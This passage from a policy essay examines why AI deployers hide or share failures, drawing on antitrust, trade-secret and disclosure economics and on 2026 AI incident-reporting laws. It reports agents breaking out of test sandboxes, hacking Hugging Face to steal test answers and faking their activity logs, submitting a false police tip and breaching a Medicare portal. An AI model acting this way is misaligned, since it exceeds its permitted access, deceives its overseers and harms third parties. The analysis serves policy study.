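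Later experience in cybersecurity gives these models mixed support. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified an industry sharing centre. This is consistent with free riding, but companies that feared bad publicity would have answered the same way, and some may not have belonged to a centre. By 2014, the US antitrust agencies were describing a good deal of sharing between private companies. Mondaq reports that organisations have shared more over the past decade, often relying on legal protections that Congress passed in 2015.

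Companies have therefore shared some information, which suggests that free riding can be overcome. This doesn't refute Gordon and colleagues, who predicted no sharing only in the absence of extra incentives. None of this evidence compares more competitive industries with less competitive ones, so it can't confirm Gal-Or and Ghose's most surprising prediction. AI failures also differ from cyber-attacks because they often involve no attacker, and companies may find it easier to cooperate against a common enemy.

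### Which failures are worth hiding from a rival

Knowing about a failure gives a company a competitive advantage only if a rival would act on the same knowledge and would not soon have discovered it anyway. A lender might discover, for example, that its model misreads the income of self-employed applicants and rejects many who would repay. Once it has corrected the model, it can lend to good customers whom its rivals still turn away, and it would lose business if it warned those rivals.

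The insurer has much less to protect. Its faulty summaries led it to approve about $20,000 of bad claims a week. If a competitor of the same size had the same problem for a year, it would lose about $1 million, or 0.2% of a $500 million profit. That is unlikely to change what either company charges. The provider might also fix the model for all its customers at any time, which would end the insurer's advantage.

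Fixes and tests are usually worth more than warnings. The insurer might spend months adjusting its prompt, or pay a reviewer for about 630 hours to check 3,800 summaries and turn them into a test set. A competitor given the results would avoid much of that expense, though it would have to adapt the tests to its own policies. The insurer can reasonably keep the test set or charge for it, and still tell others to look for missing exclusions.

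The incentive to share jailbreaks is harder to judge. An insurer that shares the exact wording of a jailbreak helps its competitors block the fraudster who used it, and he may then give up. But he may instead move on to the company with the weakest defences, in which case each insurer benefits a little if its competitors remain easier targets.

Deployers in different trades have almost no competitive reason to hide failures from each other. A hospital doesn't lose patients when a law firm's contract summaries improve. But their reports may also be less useful to each other. In the illustrative pool of 20, rivals save $10,000 and lose $2,000 in competitive advantage. Members from different trades would lose no advantage, but each report would have to save each peer at least $8,000 for them to do as well as the rivals. If a report saved only $4,000, each member would gain $16,000 instead of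 $92,000. Close competitors can therefore be the best partners for sharing, even though they have the most to lose from it.

Brundage and colleagues notice the same tension among developers that test their systems for weaknesses. In very competitive fields such as self-driving cars, companies have a lot to gain from pooling their findings, but they also have the most valuable secrets to protect.

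### Trade secrets

American law protects information as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. European law is similar. Knowledge of what doesn't work can qualify. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act in some form, and the Act's official commentary gives the example of long and expensive research proving that a process won't work.

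The insurer's tuned prompt and test set could well qualify as trade secrets. Its warning about missing exclusions is a weaker candidate, because competitors using the same model might notice the problem themselves and would gain little from hearing about it early. A fact isn't a trade secret merely because disclosing it would embarrass the company.

Publishing a trade secret usually ends its legal protection, but an owner can share it in confidence and keep that protection. Trade secrecy therefore gives an insurer a good reason not to post a test set online, but a much weaker reason not to show it to five other insurers that have signed a confidentiality agreement. Trade secret law also lets the insurer give away its own information, since the right to keep it secret belongs to the insurer. The insurer doesn't have that right over information belonging to the model's provider, and the supply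 contract may also restrict sharing it.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that a neutral third party could collect private reports under a non-disclosure agreement and remove the identifying details. This would reduce the reporting company's costs but not the temptation to free ride. If anonymity cut the cost of a report from $60,000 to $15,000, the company would still lose $15,000 by contributing to an open pool. Anonymity is also hard in a small market, where competitors may recognise a company from the type of claim or the date of the failure.

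### Antitrust law and exchanges between rivals

Antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition, and some exchanges of information can help competitors reach such agreements. In 2014 the two federal agencies that enforce the law, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, tried to reassure companies that wanted to share information about cyber-attacks. Their *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* explains that properly designed sharing is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

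The agencies usually judge an exchange under the "rule of reason", comparing competition with and without the agreement. They consider what information companies share and why. A technical description that helps others recognise a virus does not reveal the company's prices. Sharing information about current or future prices, costs, output or business plans is much riskier, because competitors could use it to coordinate.

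The statement deals with cyber threats, so it may directly cover some jailbreaks but not missing exclusions. Its reasoning should still apply to a warning that a model has been dropping exclusions since mid-March. It would be less reassuring to an insurer reporting that its model had been quoting flood cover 8% too low, because competitors would learn something about its premiums.

The Year 2000 problem may be a closer parallel than a cyber-attack, since it was a flaw in products that many companies had bought: old software that they feared would misread dates. The 2014 statement cites 1998 letters in which the Justice Department considered plans to exchange information about fixing it. The department said it would be concerned if companies used the exchange to share prices or agree not to deal with certain suppliers. Insurers could therefore probably tell each other that a model omits exclusions,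 but they should decide separately whether to stop buying it.

Avin and colleagues suggest that independent third parties could ease antitrust concerns about testing and auditing AI systems. A third party helps only if it controls what information passes through it. Arnold & Porter (2026) describe a lawsuit alleging that turkey producers exchanged confidential price data through a company called Agri Stats and used it to cut supply and raise prices. The Justice Department filed a statement in the case in March 2026 but took no position on whether the allegations were true.

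The legal position is less settled than it was in 2014. The agencies based their statement partly on their general 2000 guidelines for collaboration among competitors. According to the law firm Pillsbury, they withdrew those guidelines in December 2024 as out of date, and one commissioner objected that this left businesses "grasping in the dark". Mayer Brown (2025) still suggested that companies consult the statement on cyber threats. In February 2026 the agencies began an inquiry into new guidelines, and the FTC asked specifically whether information and data sharing needed more guidance. They were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

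Companies that share information about cyber threats also have an explicit antitrust exemption under the 2015 law, but it may not last. The law lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reports that the current extension ends on 11 December 2026 and that banks, utilities and other industries want one that runs to 2035. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that a longer renewal has stalled because Senator Rand Paul insists on adding a provision about speech. Even a permanent renewal would do little for a deployer whose model gives wrong answers, because the exemption is for cyber threat information.

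Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI developers want a much broader exemption so they can coordinate a slowdown in AI development. Such an agreement would directly limit what competitors produce, which warning other deployers about a flaw would not do. The government's hostility to the request is therefore weak evidence about how it would treat a failure-sharing pool.

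Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption for developers, but many wanted official guidance. Several recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. Deployers could also request one. For example, a group of insurers might propose to exchange only the model's name, the symptom and the date it appeared, and to ban any discussion of premiums or joint decisions about suppliers. A favourable letter would give the department's current view of the plan, but private parties could still sue them.

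## Reputation and the costs of publicity

Suppose the Justice Department approves the insurers' plan and they begin to warn each other about missing exclusions. A journalist then obtains the first warning and publishes it, naming the insurer that sent it. The other insurers already knew everything in the story, but now that insurer's customers may leave, a regulator may ask why it learned of the failure from a newspaper, and policyholders who accepted a demand for money may ask for a review.

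The harms of publicity are those that would disappear if everyone who knew about the failure kept it secret, such as lost customers and hostile headlines. The engineer's note would still be dangerous, because a court could order the insurer to hand it over. Warning a competitor would still take staff time and might still give up a small advantage. Publicity accounts for only part of the risk of lawsuits. A news story may prompt families to sue who never knew that a model had read their claims, but the note helps them win.

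The distinction affects which remedies could work. If a trade association passed on the insurer's warning without the insurer's name, that would prevent most of the reputational damage, but not the legal risk or the free riding.

### When silence counts as bad news

Fear of a bad reputation can also push companies to publish. Grossman (1981, *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*) and Milgrom (1981, *Good News and Bad News*) showed that careful buyers treat a seller's silence as a sign of poor quality. Under the right conditions, every seller except the worst therefore discloses.

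Suppose five insurers have AI error rates of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. Each knows its own rate and can prove it at no cost. Customers know the five rates, but not which insurer has which. If nobody publishes, customers assume the average of 3% for each insurer. The insurers at 1% and 2% then gain by publishing, and once they do, customers should assume an average of 4% for the other three.

| Error rates of the silent insurers | What customers assume about each | Who gains by publishing |
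|---|---|---|
| 1%, 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% | 3% | The insurers at 1% and 2% |
| 3%, 4%, 5% | 4% | The insurer at 3% |
| 4%, 5% | 4.5% | The insurer at 4% |
| 5% | 5% | Nobody |

The last insurer gains nothing by publishing, but customers can work out its rate anyway.

Fairly small harm from publicity is enough to stop this process. Suppose press attention hurts an insurer as much as a rise of 0.6 percentage points in customers' estimate of its error rate. The insurers at 1%, 2% and 3% still publish. Publishing would lower customers' estimate of the 4% insurer's error rate by only half a point, so that insurer stays silent along with the one at 5%, even though their customers most need to know.

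The argument also holds only if customers notice what a company leaves out. Policyholders who don't know that their insurer uses a language model won't think less of it for not reporting the model's mistakes. But a large employer buying cover for its staff can ask each insurer how often its AI makes mistakes, and treat a failure to answer as a bad answer.

Companies can also publish disclosures that reveal very little. Allmendinger and colleagues cite cybersecurity research showing that companies that warned investors about the risk of a breach were more likely to suffer one later. The link weakened after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to publish such warnings regardless of how exposed they were.

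### Deployers that never counted their errors

Dye (1985) argued in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* that companies can also stay silent because outsiders often can't tell whether a company is hiding bad news or has no news to publish.

Suppose there are now 100 insurers. Fifty of them count their errors, ten at each rate from 1% to 5%. The other 50 have the same mix of rates but have never measured them. The 30 insurers that know their rate is 3% or lower publish it, while the 20 at 4% and 5% keep quiet. Customers see 70 silent insurers, with an average error rate of

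(50 × 3% + 10 × 4% + 10 × 5%) ÷ 70 ≈ 3.4%

An insurer that knows its rate is 5% can therefore appear to have a rate of 3.4% by not publishing. An insurer at 4% would look worse if it published, so the process that exposed the 5% insurer in the earlier example doesn't start.

When fewer companies measure their AI errors, hiding a bad record is safer, because deployers that hide failures are harder to tell apart from those that have no record of theirs. If 90 of the 100 insurers counted their errors, only those with a 5% error rate would hide it, and customers would assume a rate of about 4.3% for any silent insurer. If only 32% counted them, the same share that had a process for logging AI problems in BSI's poll, customers would assume about 3.2%, barely worse than the true average of 3%.

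Dye assumed that chance determines whether a company has information, but a deployer can decide whether to collect it. If reputation were the only concern, an insurer in the 50–50 example should start counting its errors. It could publish a good result and keep quiet about a bad one, so customers' estimate of its error rate would average about 2.6% instead of 3.4%. The reasons not to count are that it takes months of a reviewer's time and creates records that a court could demand.

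A law that required insurers to publish every rate they measured would remove this reputational benefit. Insurers that measured their rates would average 3%, and customers would assume 3% for any that didn't. Unless the law also required insurers to measure their rates, some would probably stop doing so.

Even a company with very large archives may not know about its own failures. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes how its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests that were supposed to have no internet access. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts of such tests, found three incidents and disclosed them in July. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, it found a set that the search had missed. That set contained a fourth incident, from January, which a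 deployer that deletes its logs after a month could no longer have found. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, checked 9.2 million of them more closely and found no other case as severe.

In a follow-up letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, some members of the US Congress asked whether anyone at Anthropic or the security company Irregular had noticed unusual activity in the test environments before 23 July. They also asked whether anyone had collected network logs and who was responsible for reviewing them. On 10 August they had already asked Anthropic about unusual activity, and they complained that its reply had not addressed the question. Voluntary disclosure can therefore lead to harder questions about what else a company should have noticed, which it would have avoided, at least for a while, by saying nothing.

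### How share prices respond

Researchers can estimate what bad publicity costs a listed company with an event study, which compares the company's share price after the news with a prediction of how it would have moved anyway. For each day, they calculate

abnormal return = R − (α + β × M)

Here R is the return on the company's shares, M is the return on the market, and α and β describe how the shares usually move with the market. Suppose α is zero and β is 1.2, and the insurer's shares fall by 3% on a day when the market falls by 1%. The expected return is −1.2%, so the abnormal return is −1.8%. If the insurer is worth $6 billion, that is a loss of $108 million. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days. Part of the loss reflects the fines, compensation and repairs that investors expect, so a researcher has to subtract those to find the damage to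 reputation.

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) estimates an average short-term cumulative abnormal return of −21.04% after AI incidents at five US banks and financial services firms. The firms also had higher bankruptcy risk and weaker operating cash flow than firms without incidents.

Five firms are too few to establish what an AI failure normally costs. An unweighted average loss of about 21% could mean that four firms lost 5% each and the fifth lost about 85%. Financial trouble might also cause both a fall in a firm's share price and more failures of every kind, including AI failures.

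The choice of benchmark can distort an event study too. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) explains that AI news about one company can move the industry index that researchers compare it with. If the insurer's bad news pushed other insurers' shares down by 1%, using them as the benchmark would understate the insurer's loss by about one percentage point. This probably matters little for the five financial firms, since Durongkadej and colleagues estimated that the wider industry lost only 0.13% over three days.

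Studies of cyber-attacks draw on more events. Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues (2024) took the dates of cyber incidents at listed companies from newswire headlines between 2012 and 2022. Using a three-day window around each event, they found abnormal returns similar in size to those in earlier studies. Ostertág and Stanek, in *Impact of cybersecurity incidents on stock prices*, looked instead at mandatory SEC filings and found that these also had a measurable effect on share prices. But a cyber-attack can cost a company a lot even if no customer ever hears of it, so we can't assume that publicity alone caused these effects.

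A company may be able to soften the reaction by warning investors in advance. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, Jiang, Neyland, Wang and Zhang (2026) found in *Artificial intelligence: Problems and bias* that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed the risk. This finding has more than one possible explanation. Investors may have marked the shares down when they read the warning, so that a company loses, for example, 1% then and 2% after the incident instead of 3% after the incident. Companies that write good warnings may also handle failures better. Disclosing a risk is also much less embarrassing than reporting an actual failure.

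When a failure has already happened, a company has to compare the cost of publishing it with the risk of being caught. Let D be the cost of publishing, E the cost if somebody else exposes the failure later, and q the chance of exposure. On publicity costs alone, publishing is cheaper only if

D < q × E

If publishing would cost the insurer $100,000 and exposure would cost it $1 million, silence is cheaper on average unless the chance of exposure is above 10%. The operator of a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian has good reason to speak first because the crash will almost certainly reach the news, whereas the insurer's missing exclusions very probably won't. This calculation explains silence about drift even if the average penalty isn't huge. The average fall in share prices after a failure also doesn't help the insurer decide much, unless researchers separate the failures that companies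 announced from those that others uncovered.

How much a deployer has to lose depends on its business. Pomerantz (2026), a law firm that represents shareholders, warns that even minor AI glitches could significantly damage a company's reputation, particularly if its products or services depend on AI. An insurer sells cover against floods and fires, and most of its customers would probably forgive a faulty AI summary more easily than a refused claim. Public hospitals and town councils have no share price to protect, though their managers may still fear a scandal.

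Bad publicity also does some good, because companies can avoid it by having fewer failures. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study of US mines, where injuries became less common after a rule required operators to report their safety records to investors. In another study, AI providers narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit published them. None of these companies had a choice about publication. A scheme that promised every deployer anonymity would probably collect more reports, but it wouldn't put this pressure on companies to reduce failures.

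### Four disclosures in 2026

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described several ways Claude had overstepped during tests and everyday work. It had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee.

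One of these tests led to a public complaint from Philadelphia police. Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On a page about an unsolved murder, the model filled in a tip form and wrote that it had seen someone matching the description, although the site gave no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts and making purchases, but not submitting forms.

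The model sent the tip on 18 July, and Hoefer writes that Anthropic detected it in late September. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) recounts that the police told reporters they heard about it from Anthropic on 7 October, two days before the company published its report. The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to an investigator, and called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic was unaware of the tip for about ten weeks of the 81 days before it told the police, so a promise to report known failures faster would have shortened the delay only slightly.

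Anthropic had left out the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Philadelphia was still in the news within about five hours of the report, when *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) covered its police department's complaint.

Hoefer describes another case from the same disclosure, in which a model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, none of which went through. The White House's AI task force responded to Anthropic's disclosures by announcing that developers must report incidents immediately. The authorities objected mainly to the failures and delays, not to the company's decision to publish. Still, a cautious executive at another company might notice that a tip caught by a spam filter became national news only after Anthropic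 reported it.

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). An OpenAI agent also breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not hear about it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". As in Philadelphia, a failure with little direct effect drew strong criticism after a long delay.

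Meta waited for press reports before confirming that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test. CNN covered the case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026).

Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $6.3 billion to hackers in late October. According to Futurism's November account of the company's investigation, the attackers prepared for months, using sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that the tool, one of Binance's own, was the only new element of the attack.

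Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta develop AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI were also deployers when they used their own agents for their own work, while Meta was testing a model as its developer. Binance is the most similar of the four to the insurer, because it was a deployer and AI is not its main product. But it could hardly have hidden a theft of that size, so we can learn little from its case about whether a deployer should disclose a failure that nobody has noticed.

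These four cases can't settle whether candour benefits companies. All of them became public, so companies that kept similar failures secret are missing from the comparison. The failures also ranged from a tip in a spam folder to the loss of billions of dollars, and reactions may have differed more because of the harm than because of how each company disclosed it. Share prices provide little evidence, because only Meta of the four already had publicly traded shares, and those move for many other reasons. Anthropic only filed for a stock market listing in October. It is also too early to know whether any of these companies lost customers.

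### Jailbreaks and the case for waiting

Publishing some failures is dangerous for reasons unrelated to reputation. A working jailbreak immediately lets people misuse a model even if they could never have found the jailbreak themselves. OECD's *US Government Restricts Access to Anthropic's Advanced AI Models Over Security Concerns* (2026) reports that the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models in June amid concerns that people could jailbreak them to help with hacking. The entry records no actual harm. A provider that could lose customers to such an order has strong reasons both to fix jailbreaks and to keep them secret.

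Coordinated disclosure, a standard practice in software security, is meant to address both problems. The person who finds a flaw first tells the supplier privately, with enough detail to reproduce it. The supplier confirms the flaw and prepares a fix, and the two sides agree on a publication date. The finder publishes once the fix is available, or when a deadline passes without one. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in widely used software, normally sets a 90-day deadline.

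Waiting for a fix before publishing a jailbreak can reduce deployers' losses, and a deadline can keep the wait from lasting too long. Suppose a fraudster using a jailbreak costs deployers $5,000 a week, and publishing it would raise that to $50,000 a week until the provider fixed the model. If the fix takes six weeks, publishing immediately costs deployers $300,000, while waiting for the fix costs them $30,000. But a provider under no pressure might take 40 weeks, which would cost deployers $200,000. With a 13-week deadline, they would lose $65,000 before publication and, if publicity then forced a fix within two weeks, another $100,000. The total of $165,000 is $35,000 less than they would lose without a deadline, even though the provider missed it. A provider that knows about the deadline will probably try to meet it.

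This procedure fits the jailbreak of the insurer's chatbot fairly well. The insurer has the exact wording, the provider can test it within minutes, and both want to keep it from other fraudsters in the meantime. The insurer can also change its secret payment limit the same day, without waiting for the provider. But jailbreaks are harder to fix than most software flaws. A filter that blocks a request to play a trainer briefing new staff may miss a request to play an auditor, and the same trick may work on other companies' models. The insurer might therefore have to warn several providers. When it publishes, it could describe the type of trick without giving the wording that worked.

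Drift is a much poorer fit. The provider can't always reproduce it from one example, since the evidence may be a rise from 2% to 3% across thousands of confidential files. The provider may not consider the change a flaw if the same update improved the model for most customers. And if a season of floods caused the drift by changing the insurer's claims, no supplier has anything to fix. An agreement to wait for a fix could then last until the deadline for no reason.

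Waiting also does more net harm in the case of drift, because there is usually no attacker who could exploit a warning. Suppose the provider's update adds ten faulty summaries a week at each of the 20 deployers in the earlier example. If the insurer told only the provider and waited 90 days, the other 19 would produce about 2,470 extra faulty summaries, many of which they could have caught if they had known what to look for. An exception would be a fraud detector that has stopped flagging a certain kind of claim, since a public warning would tell fraudsters which claims to send. But for missing exclusions, the insurer could safely warn the provider and the other deployers on the same day.

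## Reporting laws and the deployer failures they leave out

So far the insurer has been free to decide whether to tell anybody about its missing exclusions, but a law could require it to. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require some companies to report AI incidents to a public authority, and the US government began building a reporting system in the autumn of 2026. Most of these duties apply to companies that develop AI. Older American rules on car crashes and medical devices also cover organisations that only use a product, so they offer some evidence of how a duty on deployers might work.

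### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

Article 73 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 73*, requires the provider to report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority, a national regulator, of the country where it happened. The report is due as soon as the provider has established that the system probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the deployer, learns of it. The limit is ten days if somebody has died, and two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure or is a "widespread infringement" that harms people's collective interests in several member states.

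An incident or malfunction is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists "significant drops in accuracy" among its examples of incidents and malfunctions, so drift can be the start of a serious incident. But the Act does not require anyone to report a drop in accuracy that has not yet led to one of the four results. Under the draft, a breach of rights is also reportable only if it significantly interferes with those rights on a large scale. This would cover a credit-scoring system that rejects everybody from certain neighbourhoods, but probably not the wrongful rejection of a single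 borrower.

Deployers have their own duty under Article 26(5) to report a serious incident immediately to the provider, and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities. If a deployer has reason to think that normal use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must also warn the provider and the authority and stop using the system, even if nobody has been harmed. The same paragraph requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. Monitoring matters for silent errors because a reporting deadline can't start until somebody notices the failure.

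Under the draft guidance, "immediately" means within 24 hours, according to Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* adds that a deployer takes over the provider's reporting duty if it can't reach the provider or gets no answer within 24 hours.

A report under these articles would reach two of the insurer's five possible recipients, the provider and a public authority. The authority must notify the Commission and, if the incident involves fundamental rights, the bodies that protect those rights. Article 73 doesn't require anyone to publish the report or pass it on to other deployers.

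In July 2026 the EU postponed much of this. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards, unprepared national authorities, and a heavier compliance burden than expected. The European Union's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* now delays the main rules for systems in sensitive uses such as hiring and credit, including Article 26, until 2 December 2027. Article 73 is in a different chapter and has applied since 2 August 2026.

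Until December 2027, a provider's deadline for reporting a serious incident may start when its customer becomes aware of it, even though Article 26 doesn't yet oblige the customer to tell the provider. A provider could argue that Article 73 has no practical effect for these systems yet, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk have also been postponed.

### California's law and the breach of Hugging Face

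California's SB 53 requires frontier developers, the companies that train models with the most computing power, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If lives are in imminent danger, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, defines these incidents the same way but allows 72 hours to report them. Illinois has copied the definition too.

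None of the three laws requires a company to report if it only uses somebody else's model. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a confidential portal that also accepts reports from the public. A deployer's engineer could therefore file a report voluntarily, but only about a critical safety incident. The California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts the reports from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't request copies.

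An event in the summer of 2026 showed how narrow the definition is even for developers. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyber-attacks. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how the company had turned off the filters that normally block such activity and confined the agents to a sandbox, an environment without internet access. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 of them joined the attack.

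KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without help, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI came forward on 21 July. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

Arnold and Llerena explain why by going through the definition's four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

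OpenAI had designed its test to provoke hacking, but not an attack on a real company, so the breach arguably fell outside the test. In July it was unclear whether the agents had deceived anyone or had just used every available means to finish the task. The evaluator METR later found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which strengthens the case for deception. But the condition about catastrophic risk would still be hard to meet, because the breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries.

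Arnold and Llerena object that this is backwards. It often takes an investigation to tell whether a model was deceptive or how much risk it posed, and governments need reports to decide what to investigate. They also point out that a report under these laws needs little more than a date and a short summary, so the authorities might have learned very little even from a reportable breach.

OpenAI did notify EU authorities. EU law separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argued in October that the breach was reportable under EU law but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI itself asked California for a stronger law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

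OpenAI both developed and deployed these agents, and SB 53 still didn't require a report. Hugging Face, which knew about the attack first, had done neither. Like many people harmed by somebody else's AI, it had the best early evidence but no obligations under the AI reporting laws.

### Two proposals for wider reporting

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the public learned of that summer's incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators and voluntary announcements, even though several reporting laws already existed. It recommends requiring developers to report both incidents and near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use. It also calls for rules on which data developers must preserve, independent investigations of serious events, and checks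 that developers have made the repairs they promised.

These changes would very probably have made the Hugging Face breach reportable. They would also cover a developer that uses its own agents internally. But the proposals apply only to frontier developers, so they wouldn't cover the insurer. GovAI wants the industry to share what investigators learn. If that means sharing only with other developers, a hospital or insurer that uses the same model could still find out after everyone else.

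Work from the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University comes closer to the deployer's problem. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, an October response to New York's law, Matias and Zhang (2026) criticise the law for deciding which models to cover by the money and computing power used to train them. Researchers at the University of Toronto had shown in June that AI models anyone can download and run could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads between devices. A law that covers only the most expensive models could miss this kind of danger.

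Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to extend to every company involved in deploying a system, mainly because the developer of an open-weight model, which customers download and run on their own computers, often can't see what happens after the download. If the insurer used such a model, its provider would have no traffic to monitor and no record of the faulty summaries, so only the deployer could report them.

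Matias and Zhang would judge risk by how independently a system acts, where people use it, and which tools it can operate. An agent with access to a company's bank account would be an obvious candidate for inclusion. The insurer's model only writes summaries for people to read, so it would score low on independence and tools, though a regulator might still include it because its output affects people's claims. Matias and Zhang also admit that nobody has agreed on standards for AI incident reports, without which a larger set of reports could be very hard to compare.

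### Federal rules and a bill in Congress

US law imposes no general duty to report AI failures. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains which older rules might apply. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. All 50 states require companies to notify people about certain leaks of personal data, and some federal laws add duties in areas such as health care and finance. An AI failure that is neither a leak nor a cyber-attack will usually trigger none of these rules.

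Hoefer writes that after the White House's AI task force demanded immediate reports in October 2026, it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for developers to file them. The demand is not a statute, and it covers only developers.

A day later, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the voluntary practices mentioned earlier, together with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The practices concern "control incidents", in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator set. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the developer. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Developers can report both to the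 agencies.

Including near misses improves on the state laws, but the definition still excludes most of what deployers see. When the insurer's model omits an exclusion, it does its job badly but breaks no limit on what it may do. When a fraudster tricks the chatbot into revealing the payment limit, an adversary has directed the action, and Hoefer explains that the guidance doesn't treat such events as control incidents. So drift, ordinary silent errors and jailbreaks would all fall outside the definition, even if the agencies extended it to deployers.

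A bill in Congress would go further and make reporting compulsory. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (H.R. 9477) in June 2026. Developers designated by the Secretary of Commerce would have seven days to report certain events and capabilities, including a model evading human oversight or gaining unauthorised access to other systems, the theft of a model, and capabilities that could help people make biological weapons. They would also have to report near misses in which only luck or somebody else's action prevented serious harm. The maximum penalty would be $2 million per violation, with each day counting separately.

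This bill would very likely have required OpenAI to report the breach, because its agents gained unauthorised access to another company's systems in a way the test wasn't designed to provoke.

The bill also addresses the fear of lawsuits. Nobody could use a report against the developer in court or demand it through discovery. The same protection would cover material written solely to prepare the report. Filing a report would not waive legal privilege. Governments couldn't use the information to regulate or take action against the developer, except to enforce the reporting duty. A plaintiff could still prove a case with evidence from other sources.

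Even if the bill covered the insurer, the engineer's note would remain open to legal discovery because she wrote it for her colleagues, not for the government. A lawyer might therefore advise staff to investigate only as part of preparing a federal report, which could keep useful findings from the people who run the system.

Officials, some members of Congress and other agencies could read the reports, but the public could not obtain them through freedom of information requests. Agencies could use the reports to prevent a risk to public safety, perhaps by warning deployers, though the bill doesn't require warnings. A company that fine-tunes a model (trains it further on its own data) could count as a developer if the fine-tuning raised the model above a threshold set by the Secretary. Fine-tuning a model to summarise claims would be very unlikely to do that.

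According to LegiScan, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) has one Republican sponsor, and the House has referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee. A separate proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would override the incident-reporting rules in the California, New York and Illinois laws. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July analysis of the draft, reports that the override has an exception for deployers. States might therefore still be able to write reporting rules for deployers, even if they could no longer write them for developers.

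### Crashes and medical devices

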